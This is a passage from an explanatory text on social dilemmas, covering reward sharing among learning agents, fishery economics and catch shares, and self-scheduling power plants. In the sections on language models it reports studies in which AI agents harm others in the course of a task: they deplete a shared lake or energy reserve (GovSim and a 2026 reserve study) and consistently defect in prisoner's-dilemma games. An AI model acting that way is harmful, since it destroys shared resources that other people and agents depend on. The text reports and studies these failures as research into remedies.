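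After 100 rounds, each agent draws one final pair and acts on it. Belzner and colleagues also capped each share at the agent's current reward, so no agent could give away more than it had.

### The sharer's dilemma

The experimenters varied how many agents could share, and ran each setting ten times. In both markets, the group total rose with the number of sharers, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. But agents that never shared earned more than agents that did. Belzner and colleagues call this the sharer's dilemma. An agent that shares may be exploited, and one that refuses may end up with less than if it had shared.

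The gap in earnings follows largely from the sharing rule. Suppose all agents produce the same amount and every sharer gives away s. A non-sharer keeps its s and receives a portion from one more sharer than a sharer does, since a sharer gets nothing from itself. The non-sharer therefore ends up ahead by s·n/(n − 1), whatever happens in the market.

The gap also doesn't prove that an agent gains by refusing to share, because its refusal leaves the group with one fewer sharer, which may lower everyone's reward. To see whether the agent gains, one has to compare the reward of a sharer in a group with, say, six sharers to that of a non-sharer in a group with five.

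### Why the agents share at all

An agent that reasoned about a single round would share nothing, because its utility falls by 1 for every unit it gives away, whatever the others do. In the coin example blue pays yellow for holding back, but here the money goes to all the other agents, including any that produce 4, so it doesn't buy restraint.

Belzner and colleagues describe the sharing as emergent and attribute it to the agents' "intrinsic motivation". Two of their settings suggest a simpler explanation. The standard deviation of an agent's share is at least 0.2, and the share is capped at the agent's reward. Suppose an agent has learned that sharing doesn't benefit it, and its mean share has dropped to zero. About half of the shares it draws are still positive. When ten agents produce 4 each and ξ = 2, each earns only 0.0025, and nearly every positive draw is larger than that. The agent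 therefore gives away its whole reward about half the time.

The cap also changes the incentive to produce. A share equal to an agent's whole reward rises and falls with that reward, so each agent now has some interest in keeping the price up for everyone. If shares were fixed amounts, an agent's output would not affect what it received from the others.

This probably explains much of the sharing, but not all of the rise in the group total. The agents in this example keep half their rewards on average, and ten agents would have to keep much less than that before holding back output benefited them. The search method may account for the rest of the rise. The other agents' erratic shares add noise to each agent's utility, which makes it harder to learn that higher output increases that utility. Running the experiment with a much smaller minimum standard deviation for the shares would help settle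 the question.

Other evidence suggests that the amount of experimenting can change such results. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied learning agents that all use one neural network. More experimenting was harmful there because it narrowed the range of payoffs under which the agents cooperated.

### What the shares reveal

One reason Belzner and colleagues proposed sharing was to help agents that can't expose their preferences, but they warn that shares indirectly reveal information about an agent's utilities, which an attacker could collect. The cap makes this worse because a share that has hit it equals the agent's reward exactly. In the logistic market, anyone who knows the price can divide the reward by it to get the agent's production. Two such observations at different energy levels are enough to work out the agent's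 whole production curve.

The broadcasts reveal something too. Over 100 rounds each agent announces 10,000 pairs, and their drift shows which outputs it finds profitable.

### A moving target

An agent's best choice can change a lot as the others learn. Suppose ten producers each start with an output of 0.1, and ξ = 2. An agent's best output then equals the others' combined output, which is 0.9. If all ten move to 0.9, the others' combined output becomes 8.1, and the best output rises to the maximum of 4. An agent that stayed at 0.9 would earn 0.28 while the others were at 0.1, and 0.0007 once they had reached 4.

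Researchers call this the moving target problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that it invalidates the usual guarantees that a learning program will converge, because they assume a fixed environment. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the problem is worse the less the agents know about each other's policies (their rules for choosing actions). Belzner's agents do see each other's samples, but the samples are out of date as soon as the agents update.

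In the simple market, each producer's best choice stops changing once everyone is at 4, and perfect foresight wouldn't remove the loss. But in games with several equilibria, the learning process can determine which one the agents reach. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) simulated agents that schedule electrical appliances. Agents that learned separately tended to reach the worse equilibrium. They reached the best one more often when the designers added a bonus for accepting a higher cost to lower prices for others.

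### How much reward must change hands

Later researchers replaced Belzner's freely chosen amounts with a fixed proportion. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023), all agents sign a binding contract before they play. Each keeps a fraction f of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so its utility becomes

f·r_i + (1 − f)·(average of the others' rewards).

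In the game with four coins, an agent that reaches for everything gains 1 and makes the other agent lose 2. Under the contract it gains f and loses 2(1 − f), so it does better by holding back if f is below 2/3. Each agent therefore has to hand over more than a third of its reward.

The market requires far more. When all n producers have the same output, the contract changes the payoff from producing slightly more to

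(f − ξ/n) / S^ξ.

So holding back is an equilibrium only if each agent keeps no more than ξ/n of its reward.

| Number of producers | Most each can keep at ξ = 2 | Most each can keep at ξ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **10** | 20% | 40% |
| **50** | 4% | 8% |
| **100** | 2% | 4% |

Willis and colleagues apply a stricter test, which requires cooperating to be best whatever the others do. For ten producers at ξ = 2, this lowers the limit from 20% to about 18%. They prove that in any social dilemma that meets their definition, some contract of this kind works. If each of the n agents keeps only 1/n of its own reward, everyone receives the group average and no conflict remains.

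Agents can keep more if they pay only those who affect them. In one three-player dilemma where each player's cooperation benefits just one other, the players can keep 60% if they divide their payments equally, or 75% if each pays only the player whose cooperation benefits it. Choosing whom to pay doesn't help in the market, where each producer's output lowers the price for everyone.

Finding the best set of directed payments can be as hard as finding a joint plan. Even when each agent has only two actions, the general method must satisfy n·2^(n−1) conditions on the agents' payoffs, which is 5,120 for ten agents and about 28 quadrillion for fifty. Symmetry can simplify some games. Whoever does the calculation also needs to know every agent's payoffs.

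### Reward exchange between learning agents

In more complicated games nobody can calculate the threshold, so Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They started with seven agents that had already learned to be selfish, then trained them separately in two computer games, increasing the share of rewards they exchanged in stages. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left, and never grow back in a patch that has been picked bare. The group's reward averaged 208 when agents kept 46% of their own rewards, 295 at 33% and 540 at 29%. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the threshold was between 25% and 29%. In both games, agents had to give away roughly 70% or more of their rewards.

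One agent in Clean Up became a full-time cleaner. It picked no apples and received its reward entirely from the others' harvests.

Agents without selfish habits to unlearn also came to cooperate when they kept slightly more than the threshold, though they took longer. Both thresholds are approximate because they come from five training runs.

Reward exchange also left much of the loss in place. Even at their best, the seven agents in Commons Harvest collected fewer apples than one agent did alone. All seven would have earned more if one had harvested while the others stood idle and received their shares of its reward. Willis and colleagues attribute this shortfall to the difficulty of coordinating when agents learn independently.

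A third game showed that a learning failure can look like a conflict of interest. Agents ate mushrooms that rewarded only themselves, although each would have gained by eating a kind that rewarded everyone. The benefit came much later, after more of those mushrooms had grown and other agents had eaten them, and the learning program failed to link it to the earlier choice. Starting training with one agent and gradually adding others helped, but exchanging rewards didn't.

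### Why pooling everything can backfire

Exchanging 70% of rewards helps, but in both Commons Harvest and Clean Up, agents did best at the threshold, not when they pooled all their rewards. Under full pooling, an agent has trouble telling how much its own actions contributed to its reward, and it may learn to do little.

Wolpert and Tumer had described this problem in their work on data networks. Their solution is to reward each agent with the group total minus what the total would be if the agent's action were removed. In the simple market this comes to

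S^(1−ξ) − (S − a_i)^(1−ξ).

Agent i can't affect the second term, so it can raise its reward only by raising the group total. The subtraction also removes much of the noise that the other agents' behaviour adds to the reward. However, someone has to calculate the group total with and without each agent. Independent firms are also unlikely to accept this reward, since it is negative for any producer in this market.

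Some self-interest can help agents learn a common task. Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained four simulated predators to surround their prey. Each predator combined the shared reward with a preference for its own style of hunting. The best mix they found gave the shared reward a weight of only 9 to 35%, and the predators caught the prey in about 18 steps on average, less than half as many as the best alternative took. Most of the preferred styles were hunting strategies that already worked, so the preferences also gave the predators useful knowledge, which the market producers don't get from wanting to sell more.

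### Payments that adapt, and payments with conditions

Fixed payments stop working when the scale of rewards changes. A payment of 0.2 is trivial to an agent earning 100 and impossible for one earning 0.0025. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) therefore have agents exchange the differences between their rewards. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and the two adjust their rewards by that difference. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits its partner ends up swapping payoffs with that partner, so cooperating becomes best whatever the partner does.

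In tests with 2 to 12 agents, this method kept them cooperating when the experimenters rescaled the rewards, while a rival method with fixed payments usually failed. But this method relies on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply can penalise an agent that did nothing wrong. The agents also have to disclose their rewards.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) avoids that disclosure by having each agent judge another's situation by how much it would value being in that situation itself. In a test where some agents valued apples more than others, the method still divided the apples and the cleaning almost equally. But it can't direct more apples to the agents that value them most, because it has no information about which agents those are.

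Another approach, gifting, lets agents choose when to give some of their reward to others, by making this one of their actions. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) tested this in games where hunting together yields the highest reward but hunting alone is risky. Early gifts reduced the risk, and agents that would otherwise have foraged separately learned to hunt together. Hunting together is already an equilibrium in these games, so gifts are needed only until the agents reach it. Gifts would have to continue in the market, because cooperation there is not an equilibrium.

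Unlike Belzner's shares, contracts can make payment depend on what the other agent does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, the models consistently chose not to cooperate. The most effective mechanisms were contracts that attach payments to particular actions, and mediators that choose for every player that delegates to them.

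Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of language models negotiate enforceable deals in a board game, and found that these could produce better joint results than ordinary trading. But negotiating a contract brings back the problem of misreporting. They point out that someone willing to give ten oranges for an apple has a reason to hide this, in the hope of giving only five.

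## Fishing boats sharing one stock of fish

The producers in the simulated markets lowered the price for one another, but only in the current round. Each fishing boat also leaves the whole fleet fewer fish in later years, because the fish it catches can't breed. The loss builds up slowly and can grow until the fleet earns nothing.

### How a stock responds to fishing

Economists usually analyse this with the Gordon–Schaefer model, named after the economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer, who both published their work in 1954. Lindroos builds the model from three parts in *One-player game*.

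The first is growth. If x is the stock of fish in tonnes, then without fishing it grows each year by

R·x·(1 − x/K),

where K is the largest stock the waters can support and R is the growth rate when fish are scarce. Growth is slow when there are few parents, and slow again near K, where food runs short. It is fastest at half of K.

The second part is the catch, q·E·x. Here E is the fishing effort, which can be the number of boats, and q is the fraction of the stock that one boat catches in a year. The stock holds steady when the catch equals the growth, which happens at

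x = K·(1 − q·E/R).

The third part is money. If fish sell for p a tonne and a boat costs c a year to run, the fleet's yearly profit at that steady stock is

p·q·E·K·(1 − q·E/R) − c·E.

### Twice the boats and no profit

The profit is highest where its slope is zero, which gives

E* = (R/2q)·(1 − c/(pqK)).

Under open access, anyone may fish. New boats keep arriving as long as a boat can make money, and they stop when profit reaches zero, at

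E = (R/q)·(1 − c/(pqK)).

The number of boats at open access is exactly twice E*, because each extra boat lowers the profit per boat by the same amount. Total profit is the number of boats times the profit per boat, so it rises from zero with no boats and falls symmetrically back to zero at open access, with its peak halfway between.

Suppose a bay can support 10,000 tonnes of fish, with R = 0.5. Each year, a boat catches half a per cent of the stock and costs $20,000 to run. Fish sell for $2,000 a tonne.

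| | Boats | Stock (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest profit** | 40 | 6,000 | 1,200 | $1.6 million |
| **Highest catch** | 50 | 5,000 | 1,250 | $1.5 million |
| **Open access** | 80 | 2,000 | 800 | 0 |

In the simulated market, the producers could gain only at the buyers' expense. Here the smaller fleet lands half as much fish again as the larger one, so buyers gain too. (If fishing were expensive enough, open access would leave more fish in the sea and this would no longer hold.)

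With 40 boats in the bay, each earns $40,000 a year. A 41st boat lowers the steady stock by 100 tonnes, which reduces each boat's catch by half a tonne, worth $1,000. The new boat earns $39,000, so its owner has good reason to join, but the other 40 boats lose $40,000 between them, leaving the group $1,000 worse off.

### How the loss grows with the number of owners

Many fisheries have a fixed number of companies or countries, each of which decides how many boats to send. An owner with several boats bears part of the damage that each additional boat does, so it stops sooner than newcomers would under open access. Lindroos, in *Two-player game*, works out how much sooner. Write E_i for the number of boats that owner i sends, E for the total, and b for c/(pqK). An owner that takes the other fleets as given does best when

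1 − b − q·E/R − q·E_i/R = 0.

With n identical owners, E_i = E/n, and the total comes to n/(n + 1) of the open-access fleet. Since profit per boat falls in a straight line to zero at open access, each boat still earns 1/(n + 1) of what a lone boat would. Total profit is therefore proportional to n/(n + 1)². For a single owner that is 1/4, so n owners together keep

4n/(n + 1)²

of the best possible profit.

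| Owners | Boats in the bay | Share of the best profit |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 100% |
| **2** | 53 | 89% |
| **4** | 64 | 64% |
| **10** | 73 | 33% |
| **100** | 79 | 4% |

The share doesn't depend on the price of fish, the cost of boats or how fast the fish breed. The price of anarchy is the inverse of this share, (n + 1)²/(4n), where n is the number of owners. When n is large, this is about n/4, so it grows without limit as more owners join. On roads with linear delays, the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3.

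These comparisons assume that fish stocks have already settled, which takes time. If the government cut the bay's fleet from 80 boats to 40 overnight, the catch would halve at first and the remaining boats would still earn nothing, because fish would be as scarce as before. The catch would take nearly five years to return to its old level, and the stock would take almost ten to reach 5,400 tonnes. An owner who prefers money now to money later would accept a smaller stock than 6,000 tonnes. If a species breeds slowly enough, the most profitable choice can in theory be to fish it out and invest the proceeds.

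The formula also assumes that each owner chooses a fleet once and keeps it. In other models, owners can adjust every year as the stock changes. The economist Leonard Mirman and a co-author report that these models, too, mostly end in a tragedy of the commons that worsens as the number of owners rises.

### The loss in the world's fisheries

According to the World Bank's *Giving Oceans a Break Could Generate US$83 Billion in Additional Benefits* (2017), marine fisheries earned about $3 billion in 2012 and could have earned $86 billion. They earned about 3.5% of the possible profit, roughly what the formula gives for 110 independent owners.

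The full report, *The Sunken Billions Revisited*, attributes 52% of the possible gain to spending less on boats, fuel and labour, 33% to higher prices (larger fish and more valuable species would recover) and only 15% to bigger catches. Over four decades, the world's fleet more than doubled and the number of fishers more than tripled, while the average catch per fisher fell from almost 5 tonnes a year to 2.3, despite much better equipment.

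These figures are rough. The Bank's economists treated all the world's seas as a single fishery and left out what governments would have to spend on management and enforcement. In 2009 they had put the loss for 2004 at about $50 billion. With a better model, better data and 2012 prices, their estimate for the same year rose to $88 billion. Subsidies that make fishing cheaper also attract boats, so competition between owners isn't the only cause of the loss.

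If the world cut its fishing effort by 5% a year for ten years, fish stocks would take about 30 years to recover to the ideal level. The people who lost their boats and jobs would bear most of the cost.

### Catch limits and catch shares

Grønbæk, Lindroos and colleagues, in *Game Theory and Fisheries*, describe how governments tried to control the problem. At first they capped the total catch for a season but let anyone compete for it, and too many boats joined in. Then they limited the number of boats. Owners responded by making each boat better at catching fish, even when they all knew this would use up their profits. Grønbæk and colleagues call this an almost textbook prisoner's dilemma.

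Catch shares remove the race to fish. The government still caps the total catch, but each holder has a right to a fixed fraction of it and can usually sell that right. A holder can't gain by fishing faster than the others, and the right becomes more valuable if the stock recovers. In a trawl fishery in British Columbia, owners who had competed intensely came to cooperate after the government introduced individual quotas, and at times they even pressed the government to lower the total catch.

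*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) uses records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares. It counts a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10% of its highest earlier catch. By 2003 about 27% of the world's fisheries had collapsed, and the rate among those with catch shares was about half that among the others.

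Governments may have given catch shares to fisheries that were already healthier, so Costello and colleagues matched these fisheries with others in the same ecosystem or with related species. A gap of about 7 percentage points remained, but it could still reflect which fisheries governments chose. Better evidence is that each further year under catch shares lowered the collapse rate by around half a percentage point, roughly enough to cancel the yearly rise elsewhere. The researchers calculate that if every fishery had switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9% would have collapsed by 2003.

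One weakness of the study is that it measured catches instead of stocks, because no worldwide record of fish stocks existed. A fishery can have a small catch because the fish are gone, or because a strict quota is letting them recover. The study also can't separate the effect of individual shares from the effects of the scientific catch limit and monitoring that usually come with them. In 2010 the ecologist Timothy Essington examined 15 North American catch-share programmes and found little change in the average condition of the stocks. The main effect was that catches and fishing rates varied less from year to year. Catch shares probably end the race to fish, but the evidence that they rebuild stocks by themselves is weaker.

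### Hardin's herders and Ostrom's villages

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this kind of loss famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. In his example, herders share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets all the benefit but bears only a small part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin saw two solutions, private ownership and government coercion.

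The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades collecting cases that fit neither. In Alanya, a Turkish port, about a hundred fishers shared a limited number of good fishing spots. Each September they drew lots for the spots, and every day each boat moved on to the next one, so everyone got a turn at the best. Enforcement was easy because a fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would notice an intruder. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring and graduated sanctions (penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences) among the features Ostrom found in lasting arrangements.

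Hardin and Ostrom disagree less than they seem to. Hardin's herders can't agree on rules, punish offenders or keep newcomers out, so their pasture is open-access. Ostrom's users could do all of these things. Hardin later said that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons. Ostrom refuted the claim that only owners or governments can manage a commons. We can't tell from her cases how often users succeed, and she also described Turkish fisheries where they failed. Alanya's rota set who fished where but did not limit the total catch.

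Local rules are also hard to extend across borders. Grønbæk and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of commercially valuable fish belong to stocks that several countries fish, and no government has authority over all of those countries. But countries that fish for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic stay close to cooperative levels without a formal agreement. One explanation is that each expects the others to retaliate if it takes more.

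### What fishers have to reveal

These remedies differ in how much private information they need.

| Remedy | What fishers reveal | To whom | Reason to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One plan for the whole fleet** | Each boat's costs and catches | The planner | Boats that seem cheap to run keep their places |
| **Tax on each boat** | Catches and typical costs | The tax authority | Higher stated costs lead to a lower tax |
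| **Catch shares** | Landings, and what they will pay for a share | The fisheries authority and other traders | Unreported fish don't count against the share |
| **Users' own rules** | Where they fish and how much they take | Their neighbours | A secret catch brings no penalty |

In the bay, a tax of $40,000 a boat would hold the fleet at 40, because that amount equals the damage one more boat does to the others. The tax would also take all the profit, so, as with road tolls, fishers would gain only if the government returned the money. Grønbæk and colleagues report that governments have rarely used such taxes.

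With catch shares, the government needs less information about costs, because trading moves the shares to the owners who can fish most cheaply. The government still has to choose the total catch, but share prices can guide it, as the economist Ragnar Arnason pointed out in 1990. If lowering the total raises the combined value of all the shares, the old total was too high. The government must also check what each boat lands, and crews can evade that check by throwing dead fish back into the sea.

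### Language models at the lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could manage a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five copies of a language model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and can talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, no one can fish the lake again. The five agents can each take 10 tons a month without shrinking the stock, or 120 tons each in a year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each.

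Most of the models lost the resource in every run, and several emptied it in the first month. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, sustained it for the full year in 53% of runs and collected an average of 66 tons per agent. These results pool the fishery with two equivalent scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, which were harder for the models. When the experimenters added a selfish newcomer to a group of four GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33%.

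Self-interest alone doesn't explain these failures. If the other four agents keep taking 10 tons each, an agent that takes one extra ton this month has to take two fewer next month to restore the lake. A patient selfish agent would therefore hold back until the final month. But if it expects the others to empty the lake at once, it should take as much as it can. Either pattern can be self-sustaining for most of the year, so an early collapse looks more like poor foresight or a coordination failure than a prisoner's dilemma.

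Piatti and colleagues greatly improved survival by having agents consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The prompt, which *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) outlines, also gave the agents the largest catch that would keep the stock from shrinking. The agents no longer had to calculate this limit themselves, which may explain some of the improvement.

### Newer models and stronger rules

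More recent models can still drain a shared resource. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 draw electricity from a common reserve that regrows like fish in the Gordon–Schaefer model. They told each agent to keep its own power supply going. The agents couldn't talk to each other or see what the others had taken.

When the reserve could replace as much as the agents needed, all three models preserved it almost perfectly. In the scarcest condition, the agents needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round, but the reserve could replace at most 9.2. The agents could have coped by switching off some equipment, but they drew the reserve down instead. Over 24 rounds, it averaged 39 to 58% below the level at which it regrows fastest.

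The experimenters also calculated that purely self-interested agents would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, they would deplete it about as badly as the language models did. So here, too, more patience would have been enough to preserve the reserve, even without concern for the others. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are smaller versions of models that might do better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect similar problems wherever agents share a lasting resource, such as a compute budget.

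A common rule for everyone works well when all the agents are alike. *Kant-Q* (2026) tested simple learning programs, instead of language models, on the GovSim lake. When each of five programs learned on its own from the group's total reward, they kept the fish stock from collapsing and caught an average of 113 tons each, but divided the catch unequally. A program that learned one action for all five caught the full 120 tons per agent. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives an example in which five language models, prompted to work out their roles first, each chose 10 tons in the opening month without discussing it. Equal shares would not be such an obvious choice for boats with different costs.

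The best evidence on possible remedies for agents that differ comes from the CoopEval tests by Tewolde and colleagues, although none of their four games has a stock that shrinks. They scored each group on a scale where 0% is the result if every agent refuses to cooperate and 100% is the result if all cooperate. They also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most.

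| Mechanism | Average score | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation with changing partners** | 23–32% | not calculated |
| **Repeated play with the same partners** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Repeated play is the mechanism closest to a fishery, where the same boats meet year after year. Competition between models made outcomes worse without a mechanism but better with one, because models that cooperated with each other then earned more. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that all these mechanisms can support cooperation among rational players, although for reputation the proof assumes full histories. Everyone refusing to cooperate is still an equilibrium, so a mechanism makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it.

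Researchers have begun to add Ostrom's kind of enforcement to the simulated lake. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents can report one another, and offenders can lose the right to fish. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) sets a harder task, in which five agents each need 7 tons a round while the lake's capacity shrinks from 100 tons to 56. The lake can then yield only 28 tons a round, enough for four agents. No fishing rule can keep all five going, so the group must find savings elsewhere, reduce what its members need or decide who drops out.

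## Power stations that decide for themselves when to run

In much of the United States, a single organisation, the system operator, decides each day which power stations will run. In Australia and much of western Europe, the owners decide for themselves. Researchers can therefore compare joint and independent optimisation in an industry that uses both.

### The decision to start a plant

A plant that burns coal or gas is slow and expensive to start. Its owner pays a start-up cost each time, and a further cost for every hour the plant is on, however little it produces. The plant can't run stably below some minimum output, and once started it usually has to stay on for a minimum number of hours. In the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), an electricity market in the central United States, 17% of plants needed 24 hours or more to start, according to the SPP Market Monitoring Unit's *Self-committing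 in SPP markets* (2019).

Unit commitment is the engineering term for choosing which plants to turn on and when. One owner's choice affects the others' costs per unit of electricity. A plant that is already running can often produce more electricity cheaply, but if a rival takes some of its sales, it has to recover the same start-up cost from fewer units.

### One plant too many

In *Three-Part Auctions versus Self-Commitment in Day-ahead Electricity Markets*, Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill give an example in which customers need 1,000 megawatts for one hour. A coal plant can produce up to 2,000 megawatts and costs $75,000 to start, then $10 per megawatt-hour to run. A gas turbine can produce up to 200 megawatts and costs nothing to start, but $75 per megawatt-hour to run.

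The turbine is too small to serve everyone, so the coal plant has to start in any case. Once it is running, its electricity is far cheaper than the turbine's, so the best joint plan is to leave the turbine off.

Now suppose each owner decides alone and earns only the market price. The coal plant needs a price of $85 to cover its costs while serving everyone. At that price the turbine's owner gains by running too, and the market takes the turbine's output first because its owner will accept a lower price. The coal plant must then spread its start-up cost over only 800 megawatt-hours, so the price has to rise to $103.75.

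| | Best joint plan | Separate decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Coal output** | 1,000 MWh | 800 MWh |
| **Turbine output** | 0 | 200 MWh |
| **Cost of production** | $85,000 | $98,000 |
| **Customers pay** | $85,000 | $103,750 |

The turbine's owner makes a profit of $5,750 by spending $15,000 to replace coal power that would have cost $2,000.

Under the joint plan the price is $10, which doesn't cover the coal plant's start-up cost. The operator pays the plant's owner the missing $75,000 separately. This make-whole payment goes only to the plant that needs it, whereas every plant would receive a higher price.

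### How an operator computes one schedule

The day before, each owner sends the operator an offer that lists the plant's costs and operating limits. The operator also forecasts demand for each hour. Let u_it be 1 if plant i is on in hour t and 0 if it is off, let s_it be 1 if the plant starts in that hour, and let q_it be its output. If S_i is the start-up cost, N_i the hourly cost of being on and c_i the cost per megawatt-hour, the operator looks for the schedule that minimises

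Σ_t Σ_i (S_i·s_it + N_i·u_it + c_i·q_it).

Total output must equal demand in every hour, and each plant must stay within its limits.

Sioshansi and his co-authors worked with data from New England, where the operator had 276 plants to schedule over 24 hours. That makes 6,624 on/off choices and about 10^1,994 combinations, far too many for any computer to try.

Operators long relied on a method called Lagrangian relaxation. A program sets a price for each hour and separately finds the most profitable schedule for each plant at those prices. It then raises the price in hours with too little supply and lowers it in hours with too much. This splits one large problem into 276 small ones, but the separate schedules rarely add up to exactly what customers need, so the program has to adjust them using rules of thumb.

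PJM, which runs the largest US market, later switched to branch and bound. This method first lets plants be partly on, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the total cost of any real schedule. It then fixes plants as on or off, step by step, and drops any set of choices that can't lead to a cheaper schedule than the best found so far. An operator can stop the search at any time and know how much more, at most, the schedule costs than the best possible one.

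In the New England problem, eleven schedules from the older method cost 0.5% to 1.8% more than the best schedule. The first schedule that branch and bound found was within 0.005% of the best schedule's cost. The number of combinations is therefore much less of an obstacle than it looks.

A harder problem is that schedules with almost the same total cost can leave individual owners with very different earnings. Under that first branch-and-bound schedule, the price in one hour was $115 per megawatt-hour, compared with $60 under the best schedule. Two identical plants had the same schedule in the best plan but different ones in every earlier plan. Operators have only a few hours, so they stop the program before it reaches the exact optimum. Stopping early adds almost nothing to the total cost, but an owner's earnings may depend on when the program stopped. Sioshansi and colleagues found that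 make-whole payments removed most of these differences.

### The loss in New England

In *The Cost of Anarchy in Self-Commitment Based Electricity Markets*, Sioshansi, Oren and O'Neill measured the cost of separate decisions by comparing two schedules for one day. They treated the offers that owners had submitted to New England's operator in February 2005 as the plants' true costs.

The first was the cheapest joint schedule. The second came from a simulated auction. An auctioneer announces a price for each of the 24 hours, and each owner picks the schedule that earns the most at those prices. The auctioneer then lowers the prices until any further cut would leave too little electricity. If owners offer more than customers need, the plants with the lowest average costs sell first.

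| | Joint schedule | Separate decisions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Production costs** | $5.76 million | $6.00 million | +4.3% |
| **Payments by buyers** | $16.08 million | $25.06 million | +56% |
| **Owners' profits** | $10.32 million | $19.06 million | +85% |

The extra production cost would come to nearly $90 million a year if that day was typical. Of the 108 plants that ran under the joint schedule, 73 did exactly the same when their owners decided alone. The loss arose because the other 35 divided the generation among themselves less efficiently. In the coal and gas example, by contrast, it came from starting plants that the joint schedule left off.

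The cost ratio of 1.043 is close to what Xu and colleagues found for San Francisco's roads. Buyers lose far more, because the price has to cover the start-up costs of the most expensive plant needed, and every other plant receives the same price. With fixed demand, the higher price only moves money from buyers to plant owners. It becomes a real loss if high prices make customers use less. When Sioshansi and colleagues added such customers to the coal and gas example, separate decisions lowered the total benefit to everyone by up to 4% and the customers' benefit by up to 21%.

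The simulated owners predict perfectly which plants will find buyers, so they never start a plant that can't sell its power. Real owners would sometimes make that mistake, which would add to the loss. But the joint schedule is idealised too, since it assumes honest offers and an exact solution. The simulation also leaves out the limits of power lines, which are one of the main reasons to coordinate plants.

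The joint schedule is not an equilibrium either, because at the prices that go with it, some owners would earn more by producing more or less than the operator asked. Operators prevent this by charging for deviations. Sioshansi and colleagues calculate that extra payments, set separately for each plant, could instead give every owner no better option than to follow the schedule. For the day they studied, these payments would have cost about $219,000, or 1.4% of what buyers paid.

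### Why owners misstate their costs

The operator can't observe most of the costs it uses to set the schedule. In the coal and gas example, a coal owner who reports costs honestly breaks even. If the owner instead reports a running cost of $100 per megawatt-hour, when the true cost is $10, the operator still needs the coal plant but takes the first 200 megawatts from the turbine. The price rises to $100 and the coal owner makes $72,000. The actual cost of production is $98,000, the same as when the two owners decided for themselves.

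Competition and caps on offers limit such claims, but an owner can also misstate what a plant can do. Sioshansi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that owners can profit by giving false limits on how fast their plants can change output. The operator then turns to more expensive plants that it doesn't need.

Britain's first electricity market, the Electricity Pool, had a severe form of this problem. It scheduled plants with the same program that the old monopolies had used. Owners had access to the program, so they could work out which false costs and limits would earn them the most if reported. Britain later replaced the Pool with a system in which owners decide when to run their own plants.

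In theory, the operator could set payments that make honest reporting each owner's best choice, but to calculate them it would have to find the exact best schedule once for every firm.

### Offers and profits under the two designs

A fair comparison has to assume that owners choose their offers strategically under both systems. Duggan and Sioshansi, in *Another Step Towards Equilibrium Offers in Unit Commitment Auctions with Nonconvex Costs*, make this comparison for a market of identical plants. The owners know what the plants cost to run, but the operator doesn't. In their example, each plant can produce 500 megawatts and costs $10,000 to start and $30 per megawatt-hour to run.

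Suppose there are three such plants and customers need 750 megawatts for an hour, so one plant can stay off. If the operator commits the plants, competition from the spare plant holds everyone's profit at zero, and buyers pay the true cost of $42,500. If the owners commit their own plants, the plant that supplies the last 250 megawatt-hours has to recover its whole start-up cost from them. The price is therefore

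30 + 10,000/250 = $70.

The other plant sells 500 megawatt-hours at the same price and makes a $10,000 profit. Buyers pay $52,500, or 24% more, for electricity that cost the same to produce.

The advantage of central commitment for buyers can disappear when demand is so high that every plant has to run. Each owner knows that the operator needs its plant, so under central commitment all the owners report the highest start-up cost the rules allow and randomise the rest of their offers. With three owners and caps of around $1,000 per megawatt-hour, the average price is about $600 under central commitment and $620 under self-commitment. Once make-whole payments are included, buyers can expect to pay the same under both systems if the caps are equivalent and the self-committing owners also randomise their offers.

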